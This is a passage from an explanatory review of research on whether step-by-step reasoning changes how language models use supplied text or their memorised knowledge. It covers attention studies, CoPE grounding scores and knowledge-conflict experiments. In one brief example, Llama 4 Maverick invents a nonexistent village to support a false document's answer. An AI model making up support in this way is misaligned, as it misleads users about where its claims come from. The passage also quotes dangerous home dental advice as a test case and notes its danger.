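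Segment length can distort such totals. Some heads in the early layers spread their attention almost evenly over words such as prepositions, so a long stretch of reasoning received more of it just because of its length. The attention of certain heads in the middle layers was more specific evidence. As the model wrote its answer, their attention moved forward through the reasoning, often stopping near words such as "wait", where the model had started to check its work or try another solution. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) reports the same forward movement in correct solutions to simpler mathematics problems.

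Zhang and colleagues then changed the internal activations at key reasoning tokens and found that this could flip the final answer. The answer therefore depends on the reasoning, which supports the possibility that Llama uses facts recalled in its own explanation to choose an answer. The evidence is indirect because the models in the experiment were trained for reasoning and the problems came without a passage to consult.

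*When Thinking Fails* (2025) comes closer to the experiment with the two prompts because it compares the same model with and without reasoning. Researchers gave models instructions with constraints, such as a required format, and tested them on each instruction twice, once with an immediate answer and once with reasoning first. They measured attention to the words that stated the constraints. When reasoning made a model worse at following instructions, attention to those words was generally lower while the model wrote its answer. This is a correlation, and the study tested constraints to obey rather than passages to draw facts from. Still, it shows that a model can pay less attention to relevant parts of its prompt when it reasons first.

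### Does less attention mean less use of the text?

*RecaLLM* (2026) tested whether reasoning makes models worse at using their prompts. Models had to retrieve the value for a given key from prompts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens filled with key-value pairs, so the answer depended on the prompt alone. At every length, the models did worse after reasoning than before it. Their main difficulty was copying the value. They often made one up even when the researchers had inserted the correct key and the words leading up to the value into the response. The researchers suspect that related words in the reasoning interfere with exact copying. The cafe text has only two sentences, so the effect there may be much smaller.

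Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models*, studied models that reason for a while, run a search, and then continue with the retrieved documents. The researchers varied the amount of reasoning before the search and made sure the results always contained every document needed for the answer. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. In all three reasoning models, the score fell as the reasoning before the search grew longer.

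Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to interference. A model processes text in order, so when documents follow a long stretch of reasoning, the hidden states of the document tokens partly reflect that reasoning. To measure this, they divide each document token's attention to the earlier reasoning by its attention to the document, then average the logarithm of this ratio. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the only model for which they report this measure, it rose sharply as the reasoning got longer.

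This measure would rise as the reasoning gets longer even if the model spread its attention evenly across all tokens. If a token can attend to 250 document tokens and 250 tokens of earlier reasoning, even attention gives a ratio of 1, whose natural logarithm is 0. With 2,500 tokens of reasoning, the ratio is 10 and the logarithm is about 2.3. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the model weights its own reasoning more heavily than the document. Comparing the measured values with those expected from even attention would show how much of the increase is due to length.

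Moving the documents provides better evidence. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require two to four steps:

| Position of the retrieved documents | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, after the reasoning | 25.3 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Twice, after the reasoning | 26.6 | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Once, before the reasoning | 31.4 | 16.5 | 13.2 |
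| Before and after the reasoning | 35.2 | 18.0 | 14.6 |

Placing a single copy of the documents before the reasoning raised the score for every number of steps, while repeating them after the reasoning made little consistent difference, so position matters more than repetition. Yu and colleagues attribute the gain to hidden states that the reasoning has not distorted. Another possible explanation is that, when the documents come first, the model also processes its earlier reasoning again with the documents in context, and may process it differently.

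Islam and colleagues' prompts always put the text before the explanation. The hidden states of the text's tokens therefore cannot depend on anything the model writes later, so the interference that Yu and colleagues describe cannot occur. Attention can still be diluted, and the model can still make copying errors.

Reasoning can also improve how a model uses a text. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to count items scattered through an input of 10,000 tokens. Without reasoning, the model had to take in all the items when it reached the end of the prompt, and its attention was spread across them. With reasoning, it retrieved items in a more targeted way and kept a running count. Interventions on the model's internal states supported the idea that the reasoning carries this count. Because the model had no memorised answer to use instead, the study can't show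 whether reasoning changes how much a model relies on the text rather than its memory. It does show that a model could use the prompt better while giving it less total attention, if that attention falls on the right tokens at the right time.

Total attention is also an unreliable measure of use because models often put heavy weight on *attention sinks*, tokens such as the opening marker of a prompt that attract attention without contributing specific content. According to *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, the important question is whether a trace of the prompt survives in the hidden state. On this view, the context projection is closer to the right kind of measurement than an attention weight, provided the context direction tracks the text.

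*Echoes as Anchors* (2026) gives an example in which a model's attention to text does not reflect how it uses that text. The paper examines reasoning models that repeat the question before working on it. Repetition improved their reasoning, but a general increase in attention from the answer to the original question could not explain the gain, because that attention was nearly the same at every layer with or without repetition. The researchers propose that the repeated question gives later reasoning something stable to refer to.

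An explanation that begins by restating the supplied text could help in the same way. After writing "The Daily Grind Cafe is a place to eat out", the model has a second copy of that information close to the answer and can attend to that copy. But if the restatement is wrong, the model can use the error instead of the original text when it generates later tokens.

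## What a step-by-step prompt changes in the written explanation

Researchers can also measure grounding by checking each statement in a response against the supplied text, which doesn't require looking inside the model. In one study that did this, a step-by-step prompt raised the percentage of supported statements by a few points but made the responses much shorter, so they covered less of the text. Only coverage got worse for the model whose scores the researchers list, although they concluded that step-by-step prompts weaken grounding.

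### From a response to two numbers

*Lost-in-the-Later* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called CoPE (Context and Parametric Evaluation). It gives models up to 50 short sentences from a Wikipedia article, followed by the request "With this information, tell me about" and the article's topic. Six models responded on 100 topics in each of three languages (English, Spanish and Danish), at six text lengths from zero to 50 sentences, for a total of 10,800 responses. Unlike the explanations in the cafe example, these responses describe a topic rather than give reasons for an answer.

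CoPE starts by having GPT-4o split each response into *atomic statements*, each containing one piece of information. GPT-4o breaks sentences at commas and at "and" or "or", replaces indirect references such as "she" with the topic's name, and moves dates into separate statements. For example, "She was born in Oslo in 1950 and became a chemist" becomes separate statements about her birthplace, birth year and profession. GPT-4o splits the Wikipedia sentences in the same way.

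A smaller language model then estimates *entailment*, which is whether one piece of text follows from another. It scores each statement from 0 to 1 for how well the supplied text supports it. CoPE counts a statement as context knowledge if it scores above 0.7, and as memorised knowledge otherwise.

The *context score* is the percentage of statements in the response that pass this test. *Context recall* is meant to show how much of the supplied text reappears in the response. CoPE splits the text into segments, such as quarters. For each segment, it divides the number of response statements the segment supports by the number of sentences in the segment. Two statements that repeat the same sentence both count, so recall can overstate coverage.

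Tao and colleagues chose the 0.7 threshold because it best reproduced the results of their earlier paper, *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024), which used an English-only entailment model. They then tested CoPE on artificial responses with ten sentences from the text and five about unrelated topics. The correct context score was 66.7, and CoPE's average was within 0.4 points of that in every language. But this is an easy test, because the hard cases are statements about the right topic that the text doesn't quite support. More reassuringly, the main trends hardly changed when the researchers left out all statements with entailment scores between 0.4 and 0.8.

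### How the score can rise while recall falls

Suppose two responses draw on the same 50 sentences, and each supported statement matches a different sentence:

| Response | Statements | Supported | Context score | Context recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 20 | 14 | 14 / 20 = 70 | 14 / 50 = 28% |
| Short | 8 | 6 | 6 / 8 = 75 | 6 / 50 = 12% |

The short response has the higher context score but covers less than half as much of the text. Which response is better depends on what the reader needs. A fact-checker tracing every reason to the evidence needs a high context score. Someone who asks what a contract requires also needs high recall, because a response can be fully supported and still leave out the relevant clause.

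Over the whole text, the two measures are related by a simple formula:

context recall = (context score × number of statements) / number of sentences in the text

For the long response, this gives 70 × 20 / 50 = 28%. If the text stays the same and the response gets shorter, recall falls unless the score rises enough to compensate.

The short response could be the first eight statements of the long one. If the text supported six of them, ending the response there would raise the context score from 70 to 75, although the model had used the text in the same way up to that point.

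### Six prompts compared

Tao and colleagues compared six prompts. These are the context scores for Llama 3.2 90B with 50 sentences of text:

| Prompt | English | Spanish | Danish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.45 | 70.22 | 69.33 |
| Use only the text | 75.86 | 75.86 | 76.67 |
| Use all parts of the text evenly | 61.54 | 70.21 | 64.00 |
| Use only the text, evenly | 78.72 | 78.95 | 77.50 |
| Step by step | 73.10 | 74.05 | 75.22 |
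| Step by step, using only the text, evenly | 75.10 | 78.28 | 76.91 |

The last two rows of the printed table are both labeled as the combined prompt. The first of them is almost certainly the plain step-by-step prompt, because that prompt has no other row and comes just before the combined prompt in the paper's list.

On that reading, asking for steps raised the score of the ordinary prompt by 2.7 points in English, 3.8 in Spanish and 5.9 in Danish. Adding it to the prompt that already told the model to use only the text, and to use it evenly, lowered the score by 3.6 points in English, 0.7 in Spanish and 0.6 in Danish. In all three languages, simply telling the model to use only the text worked better than asking it to reason in steps.

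Even the gain over the ordinary prompt may not come from the steps. The step-by-step prompt also instructed the model to identify relevant information "from each part of the context" and explain how it helps. Those instructions direct the model to the text, whereas Islam and colleagues' prompt adds only a request to analyse step by step. Testing the request for steps and the instructions about the text separately would show which one raises the score. Tao and colleagues report no margins of error for these scores, so the 2.7-point difference in English could be due to chance, although a rise in all three languages makes that less likely.

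Tao and colleagues write in the text that the combined prompt outscores the plain step-by-step prompt by 10–15 points, but their table shows a difference of 2.0 points in English, 4.2 in Spanish and 1.7 in Danish. They do not explain the discrepancy, though the larger figure may refer to another model or to recall.

The best prompt, which told the model to draw evenly on the text and use nothing else, also helped with summaries. It raised the context score from 83.22 to 90.51 on meeting transcripts and from 77.41 to 83.08 on collections of tweets. The summaries' similarity to human-written ones barely changed on standard measures, so the better grounding did little obvious harm to their quality.

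### Shorter responses

Both step-by-step prompts led to much lower recall than the other four prompts. Tao and colleagues note that the responses were often over 50% shorter. In their detailed figures for English, which give lengths in four bands, the step-by-step prompt made Llama's responses 67% to 76% shorter than the ordinary prompt did, and GPT-4o's 64% to 68% shorter.

Shorter responses are enough to explain the loss of recall. If Llama's responses shrink to 30% of their usual length and the number of statements shrinks in proportion, the formula predicts that recall will fall to 0.30 × 73.10 / 70.45, or about 31% of its previous value. Llama could therefore cover far less of the text without becoming more likely to add unsupported statements.

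The shorter length may also explain the higher context score. Tao and colleagues divided responses into quarters and found that the proportion of memorised material tended to rise towards the end. Islam and colleagues found that the internal context share was largest near the start of most of Llama's explanations. A model that stops early leaves out the part where unsupported statements are most common, as in the example cut off after eight statements. To rule this out, researchers could ask for the same number of sentences under both prompts, or score only the first few statements of each response.

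Tao and colleagues suggest that recall drops because step-by-step prompts encourage the model to reflect and go beyond the text, and because the reasoning uses up much of the output limit, which was generally 1,024 tokens. But a model normally has no information about such a limit, so it can't shorten its answer to fit, and the response is cut off. The step-by-step prompt asked for a JSON object with the reasoning first and the answer second, so a response that hit the limit would usually lack its closing bracket and perhaps the whole answer. Counting these incomplete responses, or repeating the test with a higher limit, would show how much the limit affects recall.

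The model may also have kept its answer brief because it had already put the details in the reasoning. Tao and colleagues do not state whether they scored the reasoning, the answer or both. Their remark about reasoning using up the output suggests that they measured only the answer's length. If they also scored only the answer, the results do not cover the reasoning, which is the part of the response that most resembles an explanation.

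### Do step-by-step prompts make models use the text less?

According to the abstract, models with a step-by-step prompt "use context even less" than the same kind of models without one. This is correct if "use" means recall, but the table shows the opposite for Llama 3.2 90B if it means the context score, and the paper later acknowledges that step-by-step prompts raised the scores. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, is an exception because it often failed to produce coherent step-by-step responses, which lowered its score.

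Tao and colleagues kept the claim in the abstract of the version they published at a 2025 IEEE data-mining workshop. They also report there that 50% to 76% of the models' output was grounded in the text, and that better prompts improved grounding by 12% on average. The 12% figure matches the relative gain from the best prompt in the earlier table, since 78.72 is about 12% more than 70.45.

In the first two versions of their study, Islam and colleagues say that step-by-step prompting improves grounding in the text, and they cite Tao and colleagues, who conclude the opposite. Tao and colleagues' table gives the claim some support, but it shows only a small increase in the context score, and their paper also reports a large loss of recall.

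The two studies' measurements are nevertheless compatible. Islam and colleagues found that a step-by-step prompt usually lowered the memory projection and left the context projection about the same. A model that adds less from memory could make fewer unsupported statements without covering any more of the text. The parallel is loose because the studies used different models, prompts and questions.

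### Lower scores for reasoning models

Two of the six models, OpenAI's o3 and Qwen 3 235B, are reasoning models. In a separate experiment on 20 topics with 20 sentences of text each, they had much lower context scores than the other models. The experiment also included a false version of each text, in which the researchers had swapped names, such as those of people and places. The English scores were:

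| Model | True text | False text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 76.32 | 66.91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.29 | 64.97 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.13 | 68.27 |
| GPT-4o | 72.11 | 69.40 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 55.30 | 52.85 |
| o3 | 49.58 | 46.34 |

All six models scored lower on the false texts, but the reasoning models dropped only two to three points, while Gemini dropped eleven. The results for individual models may be unreliable because there were so few topics. In Spanish, for example, GPT-4o scored higher on the false texts (59.17) than on the true ones (49.47).

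Tao and colleagues suggest that reasoning models score lower because their longer, step-by-step answers drift away from the text. Step-by-step prompts had the opposite problem of making responses shorter, so the low scores don't show that reasoning has the same effect in both cases.

Length could also lower the score, even without any drift. A model that writes 40 statements about a topic and restates each of the 20 supplied sentences once gets a context score of 50 and a recall of 100%, so a model can score near 50 and still use the whole text. Full use is less likely when the models had 50 sentences, because they still scored only about 55 and would have needed around 90 statements to cover everything at that score. Reporting the number of statements alongside the score would make the comparison easier to interpret.

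The reasoning models also differ from the others in their training data and size, so it is better to compare two versions of the same model. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) does this. It tested 28 models on conversation summaries and scored *faithfulness*, meaning agreement with the conversation. The ordinary version of Qwen3-235B scored 95.3%, and the version trained to reason scored 93.9%. The reasoning versions of the smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, also scored lower than the ordinary ones.

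This 1.4-point difference is far smaller than the gaps in the CoPE results. The difference in task probably explains much of the contrast, since a model asked to describe a topic has more room to use outside knowledge than one asked to summarize a text. Reasoning models also produced more complete summaries than ordinary models of similar size, so reasoning does not always reduce coverage.

### Later parts of the text

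All the models in the CoPE study used the first quarter of the text most and the last quarter least, an effect Tao and colleagues call "lost-in-the-later". The effect grew stronger as the text got longer, although the longest texts had only 50 short sentences, far fewer than these models can process.

The order of facts in Wikipedia articles is not the main cause of this pattern. The articles usually start with the most important facts, but when the researchers shuffled the sentences for 450 questions, recall from the different parts of the text changed by only about 5%. They suggest that training biases models towards earlier tokens. A simpler possibility is that a model works through the text from the beginning and stops when its response is long enough.

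Asking for steps did not correct the imbalance. The prompt that corrected it best asked the model to use all parts of the text evenly and no other source. Asking for even use without ruling out other sources lowered the context score in English by nine points compared with the ordinary prompt. A model asked to use every part of the text evenly may add background from outside the text unless the prompt forbids it.

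### Support in the text and the source of a statement

CoPE tests only whether the text supports a statement, so it can't show where the language model got it. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that what they count as memorised knowledge can include generalisations and new inferences. In the cafe example, CoPE would probably count the conclusion about saving money as memorised, because the text alone does not support it. The entailment model could also miss a conclusion that does follow from the text alone, such as a person's age at death when the text gives the years of birth and death. Step-by-step reasoning tends to spell out such conclusions, which could lower the context score even if the language model recalls nothing extra.

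A model could also get credit for using the text when it recalled the fact from memory, since all the texts come from Wikipedia, which the models have almost certainly seen in training. The researchers could estimate how often this happens by taking the responses they already collected without any text and scoring them against the 50 sentences that the model did not see.

CoPE combines entailment tests in both directions, which helps it recognise paraphrases but may also lead it to credit details that the model supplied from memory. For example, if the text says that a chemist won a prize and the response says that she won it in 1987, the response entails the text even though the text doesn't support the year.

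Tao and colleagues found that responses with higher context scores contained fewer factual errors, and concluded that better grounding reduces hallucination. They measured errors with FActScore, which checks statements against Wikipedia. The supplied texts also come from Wikipedia, so any statement they support should pass this check, and part of the correlation comes from how errors were measured. The correlation is little evidence about texts that contain mistakes, because a faithful response would repeat those mistakes.

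### Grounding in the reasoning itself

Scoring only the final answer can miss problems in the reasoning before it. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) examined small reasoning models on five sets of questions about supplied passages. Statements that the passage contradicted or did not support were a bigger problem in the reasoning than in the answers, and some correct answers followed reasoning that the passage did not support. If CoPE scored only the final answers, it may have made the step-by-step responses look better grounded than they were.

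*Beyond Correctness* (2025) found a similar weakness in models that alternate between reasoning and searching for documents. The researchers scored how faithful the models' reasoning was to the retrieved information on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. One version of a model called Search-R1 scored 0.564 out of 1, and the best model tested scored 0.586. The models' search queries, by contrast, closely matched their reasoning. Models that did better on the questions were not always more faithful to the documents, so good answers don't guarantee grounded reasoning. The scores cannot show that reasoning reduces grounding, because there was no comparison with models that answer directly. Training had rewarded the models only for the outcome, not directly for keeping each step of their reasoning close to what they had retrieved.

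## Reasoning when the text contradicts what the model remembers

When the supplied text contradicts what the model remembers, the model's answer shows which of the two it followed. Experiments with such texts don't show that reasoning makes models follow the text more. When researchers switch reasoning on and off in the same model, the differences are small, sometimes toward the text and sometimes away from it. In summaries, where the source usually doesn't contradict the model's memory, reasoning has lowered agreement with the source more often than it has raised it.

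Reasoning has little room to improve a model's answers when the text agrees with what the model remembers. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4o had to judge whether one thing causes another. It scored between 90% and 100% when the text reinforced what it had memorised, with or without a step-by-step prompt.

### How researchers build a contradicting text

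The simplest way to create a contradiction is to replace a name in a true passage with a wrong one of the same kind, such as one city with another. *FIDES* (2026) uses edits like this to study systems that search for documents before answering. Such a system may answer wrongly because the search found poor evidence or because the model ignored good evidence. Keeping the passage fixed and changing only the name rules out poor search results as the cause.

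Other tests build the contradiction into a chain of reasoning. FaithEval includes science questions with a passage that supports a wrong option. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), the conflict in these questions comes from reasoning that leads to a different conclusion, rather than from one false statement. ConFiQA has single-step questions, multi-step questions with one false fact, and multi-step questions with several. The multi-step questions are the most useful for studying explanations because a model can accept the false fact in one step and answer from memory in the next. For example, if a text places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a model might repeat that claim and still conclude that the tower is in France.

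A false passage contradicts a model's memory only if the model has memorised the true answer. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) therefore asks each model each question five times without a passage and keeps only the questions that the model answers accurately enough. This check matters especially for ConflictQA, an older dataset whose "memory" answers came from GPT-4. A newer model may have memorised different answers, so an answer that seems to follow the passage could be one the model would have given without it.

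### Why studies disagree about which source wins

Two studies reached almost opposite conclusions. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models ignored the contradicting text about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed it about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to how the researchers made the texts. Longpre and colleagues swapped names, so the rest of each passage still described the original person or place. A passage that calls London the capital of France but then mentions the Seine is easy to doubt. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

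This explanation is plausible, although the two studies also tested different generations of models. Cheng and colleagues provide some support for it, because they varied the construction but kept the models the same. When they added a false property to a real organism, models mostly relied on memory in fewer than 10% of cases. When they deleted the true property, the share rose to as much as 60%. But a text that omits a fact doesn't contradict anything, so the higher figure partly reflects models filling a gap.

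Jeripity Venkata also tested five recent models on 450 questions about facts such as a film's director or a book's author, each paired with a single sentence that named a wrong answer. When the sentence simply preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the conversation already contained the model's own answer before the false sentence appeared.

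The paper attributes this fall to the presence of the model's remembered answer alongside the text, and states that nothing else changed. But the second version of the prompt also introduces the false sentence with "New source disagrees", which warns the model of a conflict. Adding the same warning to the first version would show how much of the fall comes from the earlier answer.

Models also tend to follow the text less when the fact is well known. Once its own answer was in the conversation, Llama 4 Maverick followed the text for 84.6% of questions about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, but only 53.8% of questions about those with the most. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues, describes the same tendency for models to prefer memory for facts they are confident about and rely on the text for less familiar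 ones.

The instruction about which source to use had the largest effect. Models followed the text almost every time when instructed to answer only from the document, and between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when instructed to use their own knowledge. A test of step-by-step prompting therefore has to keep this instruction exactly the same, because changing a few words of it could easily outweigh any effect of reasoning.

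### Models that explain before they answer

Cheng and colleagues always asked for step-by-step reasoning, but they varied how they told the model to use its own knowledge. A neutral instruction asked it to combine the text with its own knowledge. A stronger one told it to use its own knowledge if the two conflicted. The strongest also required it to write down its own knowledge about the question before answering.

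The *memorisation ratio* is the number of answers that match the model's memory divided by the number that match either memory or the text. Under the neutral instruction, few models other than OpenAI's o1 exceeded 10%. The stronger instruction almost doubled the ratio, and having the model write down its knowledge raised it again. Most models then relied on memory for over 60% of commonsense questions, but few did so for scientific or factual ones.

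In the conflicting cases, the main difference between the last two instructions is that one requires the model to write the remembered facts first. Comparing them gives the study's clearest evidence about reasoning, because it suggests that the content of the steps matters. Steps that begin with recalled facts move the answer towards what the model remembers.

The effect was even larger when the supplied text was irrelevant and the model had to answer from memory. The table gives the percentage of "unknown" answers on ConflictQA:

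| Model | Combine both sources | Trust own knowledge | Write own knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.4 | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.1 | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 23.9 | 4.8 |

Newer models still have this difficulty. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first identified each model's beliefs by asking the same question in several ways, counting an answer as a belief only if the model gave it every time and rejected the alternative. They then supplied a passage that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model's belief is that debris from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction is that the gravity of Mars caused them, and the absurd one is that a dance party did.

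In most of the tasks, the model had to write an explanation and then choose one of four answers. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd contradictions than with passages that agreed with its memory, the largest such gap among the six models. When told to use only its memory, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. So under both instructions, GPT-5.2 drew on the source it was supposed to ignore.

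Writing an explanation first didn't prevent these errors. Finding out whether it made them more or less common would require a version of the test without explanations. The questions also come from collections in which each question has at least two acceptable answers. Beliefs about such questions may be easier to overturn than a belief about the capital of France, so the fall to 33.7% probably overstates how easily a text overrides firm knowledge.

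When the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage, contradictions made little difference. A model can therefore quote a text accurately and still draw a wrong conclusion from it.

*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) reports a similar weakness on logic problems. With a standard step-by-step prompt, 11 models averaged 72% when the premises matched what they had learned and 58% when the premises contradicted it. This 14-point gap might have been larger or smaller without the step-by-step prompt.

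Sun, Bai and Dredze also tested rationales, which are explanations the researchers added to the supplied passage to say why it contradicts the model's belief. Rationales made models follow the passage more, which helped when the task called for that and hurt when it called for memory. But repeating the original passage until it was equally long worked about as well or better on the passage-only task, and did less harm on the memory-only one. Both results concern text the model reads, so neither shows what happens when it writes its own reasons.

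### The same model with reasoning on and off

Some recent models have a setting that turns their internal reasoning, or *thinking*, on and off. This allows a better comparison than in the CoPE study, which compared different models.

In another study, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), Jeripity Venkata used this setting in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 200 questions covered very famous and very obscure subjects, and each came with a false document under three different instructions. Even with thinking off, the prompt required the model to write its reasoning before answering. The comparison therefore measures what internal reasoning adds to written reasoning:

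| Measure | Claude, off | Claude, on | Gemini, off | Gemini, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that followed the document, out of about 600 | 284 | 262 | 286 | 298 |
| Answers on obscure subjects that matched neither source | 46% | 48% | 51% | 50% |
| Document-following responses that claimed independent knowledge of the false answer | 4.9% | 4.2% | 5.6% | 4.7% |

Turning thinking on lowered the share of cases in which Claude followed the document by about four percentage points and raised Gemini's share by two. These shares combine results from all three instructions, one of which told the model to use its own knowledge. Following that instruction better would also lower the share, so Claude's decrease doesn't necessarily mean weaker grounding.

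When told to use only the document, all eight models in the study followed it in 95% to 99% of cases and never gave the remembered answer, so thinking could hardly have helped. A single false statement is probably too easy a test for recent models under clear instructions. Thinking would have more room to make a difference with longer texts, or with questions that require several steps from a false premise.

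The last row of the table concerns explanations in which a model accepted the false answer and invented independent support for it. When a document gave Douglas County as the answer to a question about The Hague, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village called The Hague in Douglas County, Nebraska. No such village exists, so the explanation contains a false claim that the document doesn't support, even though the answer agrees with it. The automatic check flagged this kind of claim in 15.2% of Llama's document-following responses. About 40% of flagged cases were false alarms, so the true figure is nearer 9%, and the small differences between thinking on and off mean little.

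Summaries show a slightly clearer pattern. The previously mentioned loss of faithfulness in Qwen3-235B came with a large gain in completeness, the share of important facts that the summary includes. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* allows four comparisons between versions with and without reasoning:

| Model | Completeness, without | Completeness, with | Faithfulness, without | Faithfulness, with |
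|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.9 | 56.8 | 92.9 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.2 | 60.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 59.8 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 93.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 57.3 | 61.7 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

Completeness rose by four to nine points in every pair, while faithfulness fell in three and stayed the same in one. Two of the falls were under half a point. The language model that checked the facts had a balanced accuracy of 87% against human judgements, so differences that small could come from its mistakes. The gains in completeness are much less likely to. Reasoning helped the models pick out what mattered in a conversation, but it didn't make what they wrote about it more accurate.

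In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) tested GPT-4.1 with a plain request for a summary and with eight prompts that added some form of reasoning. Most of the reasoning prompts, including a step-by-step one, scored about 60 to 62 out of 100 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of agreement with the source. The plain request scored above the average for all systems, and the reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5 did better than the reasoning prompts.

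GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in many ways besides reasoning, so its high score doesn't show that reasoning improves grounding. When Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, agreement with the source fell on all three sets of documents they tested.

Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such trend. On scientific papers, its AlignScore was 0.88 without thinking, 0.98 with a small thinking budget and 0.75 with a larger one. But its scores on SummaC, another automatic measure of consistency with the source, were 0.48, 0.48 and 0.53, so the larger budget had the worst AlignScore but the best SummaC score. With only 100 documents in each set, these results don't support a general rule in either direction.

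### How reasoning could move the balance

Several processes could link reasoning to grounding, and they work in different directions. This may be why the overall effect is small and inconsistent.

Reasoning could strengthen grounding by making the model find and restate the relevant parts of the text. The more complete summaries fit this idea, as does the experiment in which Sun, Bai and Dredze repeated the passage, although their copies were exact and a model's own restatement may not be. They also found that when the model still made mistakes after repetition, it tended to choose whichever answer appeared more often in the supplied text. A model that restated only one side of a disagreement might favour that side for the same reason.

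Reasoning can also bring up memorised facts that a model would not use in a direct answer. The most direct evidence comes from the study by Cheng and colleagues, which instructed models to write remembered facts first. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) also cites research on scientific questions in which stronger reasoning made memorised knowledge more accessible. The extra recall isn't always accurate, though. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on trivia questions without a supplied text. Thinking helped the models answer some questions they had missed without it, but also made them get wrong some they had answered correctly. The researchers suggest that when a model is unsure of a fact, longer thinking provides no new evidence and can lead it to confuse similar names or add unsupported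 associations.

The written reasoning in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* consisted largely of recalled facts. One false document described Tsutomu Seki, an amateur astronomer, as a politician. Claude leaned towards the document under one instruction and rejected it under another. Both times it recited the same three facts: he is a Japanese astronomer, co-discovered a comet in 1965 and teaches the guitar.

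Jeripity Venkata looked for this pattern across models by comparing 71 pairs of responses in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question. The reasoning in these pairs had an average similarity of 0.78, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.82 for pairs with the same answer and 0.14 for unrelated questions. The measure mainly captures subject matter, so two passages about the same astronomer would score highly even if one contained a "not" that reversed its conclusion. Still, the result suggests that most of the reasoning describes what the model remembers and only a small part deals with the choice between sources. For obscure subjects, the models' ratings of their own confidence were slightly more informative, because models tended to report lower confidence when they followed the document.

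Whatever a model writes becomes part of its input, so a recalled fact in the first sentence of an explanation can influence the rest as though it had come from the document. Claude's fall from 99.1% to 85.1% after its own answer appeared in the conversation is consistent with this, although the added warning about a disagreement weakens the evidence. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) describes a related problem, *flaw repetition*, in which apparently new attempts at a problem keep following the same faulty logic.

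Long reasoning could also draw the model's attention away from the source, as the earlier attention measurements suggest. This could explain why GPT-5 became less faithful at higher reasoning effort, but the recall of extra facts could explain it equally well, because a model that reasons for longer has more chances to add them. In the study of conversation summaries, models that reasoned for longer were not reliably more faithful either.

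An experiment could test whether reasoning weakens grounding through its length or its content. Researchers could keep the question and the contradicting text fixed and insert prepared reasoning of equal length before the answer. One version would restate the text, another would recite the facts the model remembers, and a third would contain irrelevant sentences. If length alone weakened grounding, all three would move answers towards memory compared with no reasoning. If content mattered more, the restatement and the remembered facts would have opposite effects.

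### When following the text is the wrong goal

A text that contradicts the model's memory may be outdated, mistaken or deliberately misleading. *SPARK* (2026) accounts for this by separating two kinds of case in its training data. In the first, the text is right and the model's memory is wrong, so the model should follow the text. In the second, the memory is right and the text is misleading, so the model should keep its own answer. A test that rewards following the text in both cases would favour a model that repeats any claim it is given.

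Sun, Bai and Dredze give the example of a passage about treating toothache at home that recommends sanding off the decayed part of the tooth and applying motor oil. A response that repeats this advice is dangerous even though it is fully grounded in the passage. It is correct for someone who wants to know what the passage recommends, but someone with toothache needs a model that rejects the advice.

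The example also shows a problem with using language models to grade grounding. GPT-4o was used to check whether a response to the toothache question matched the reference answer, which was that home treatment is possible. It marked the response wrong because the advice was harmful. Over 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The human graders' agreement with each other was 0.90. A grader that judges truth instead of grounding will tend to underrate grounded explanations when the text is false.

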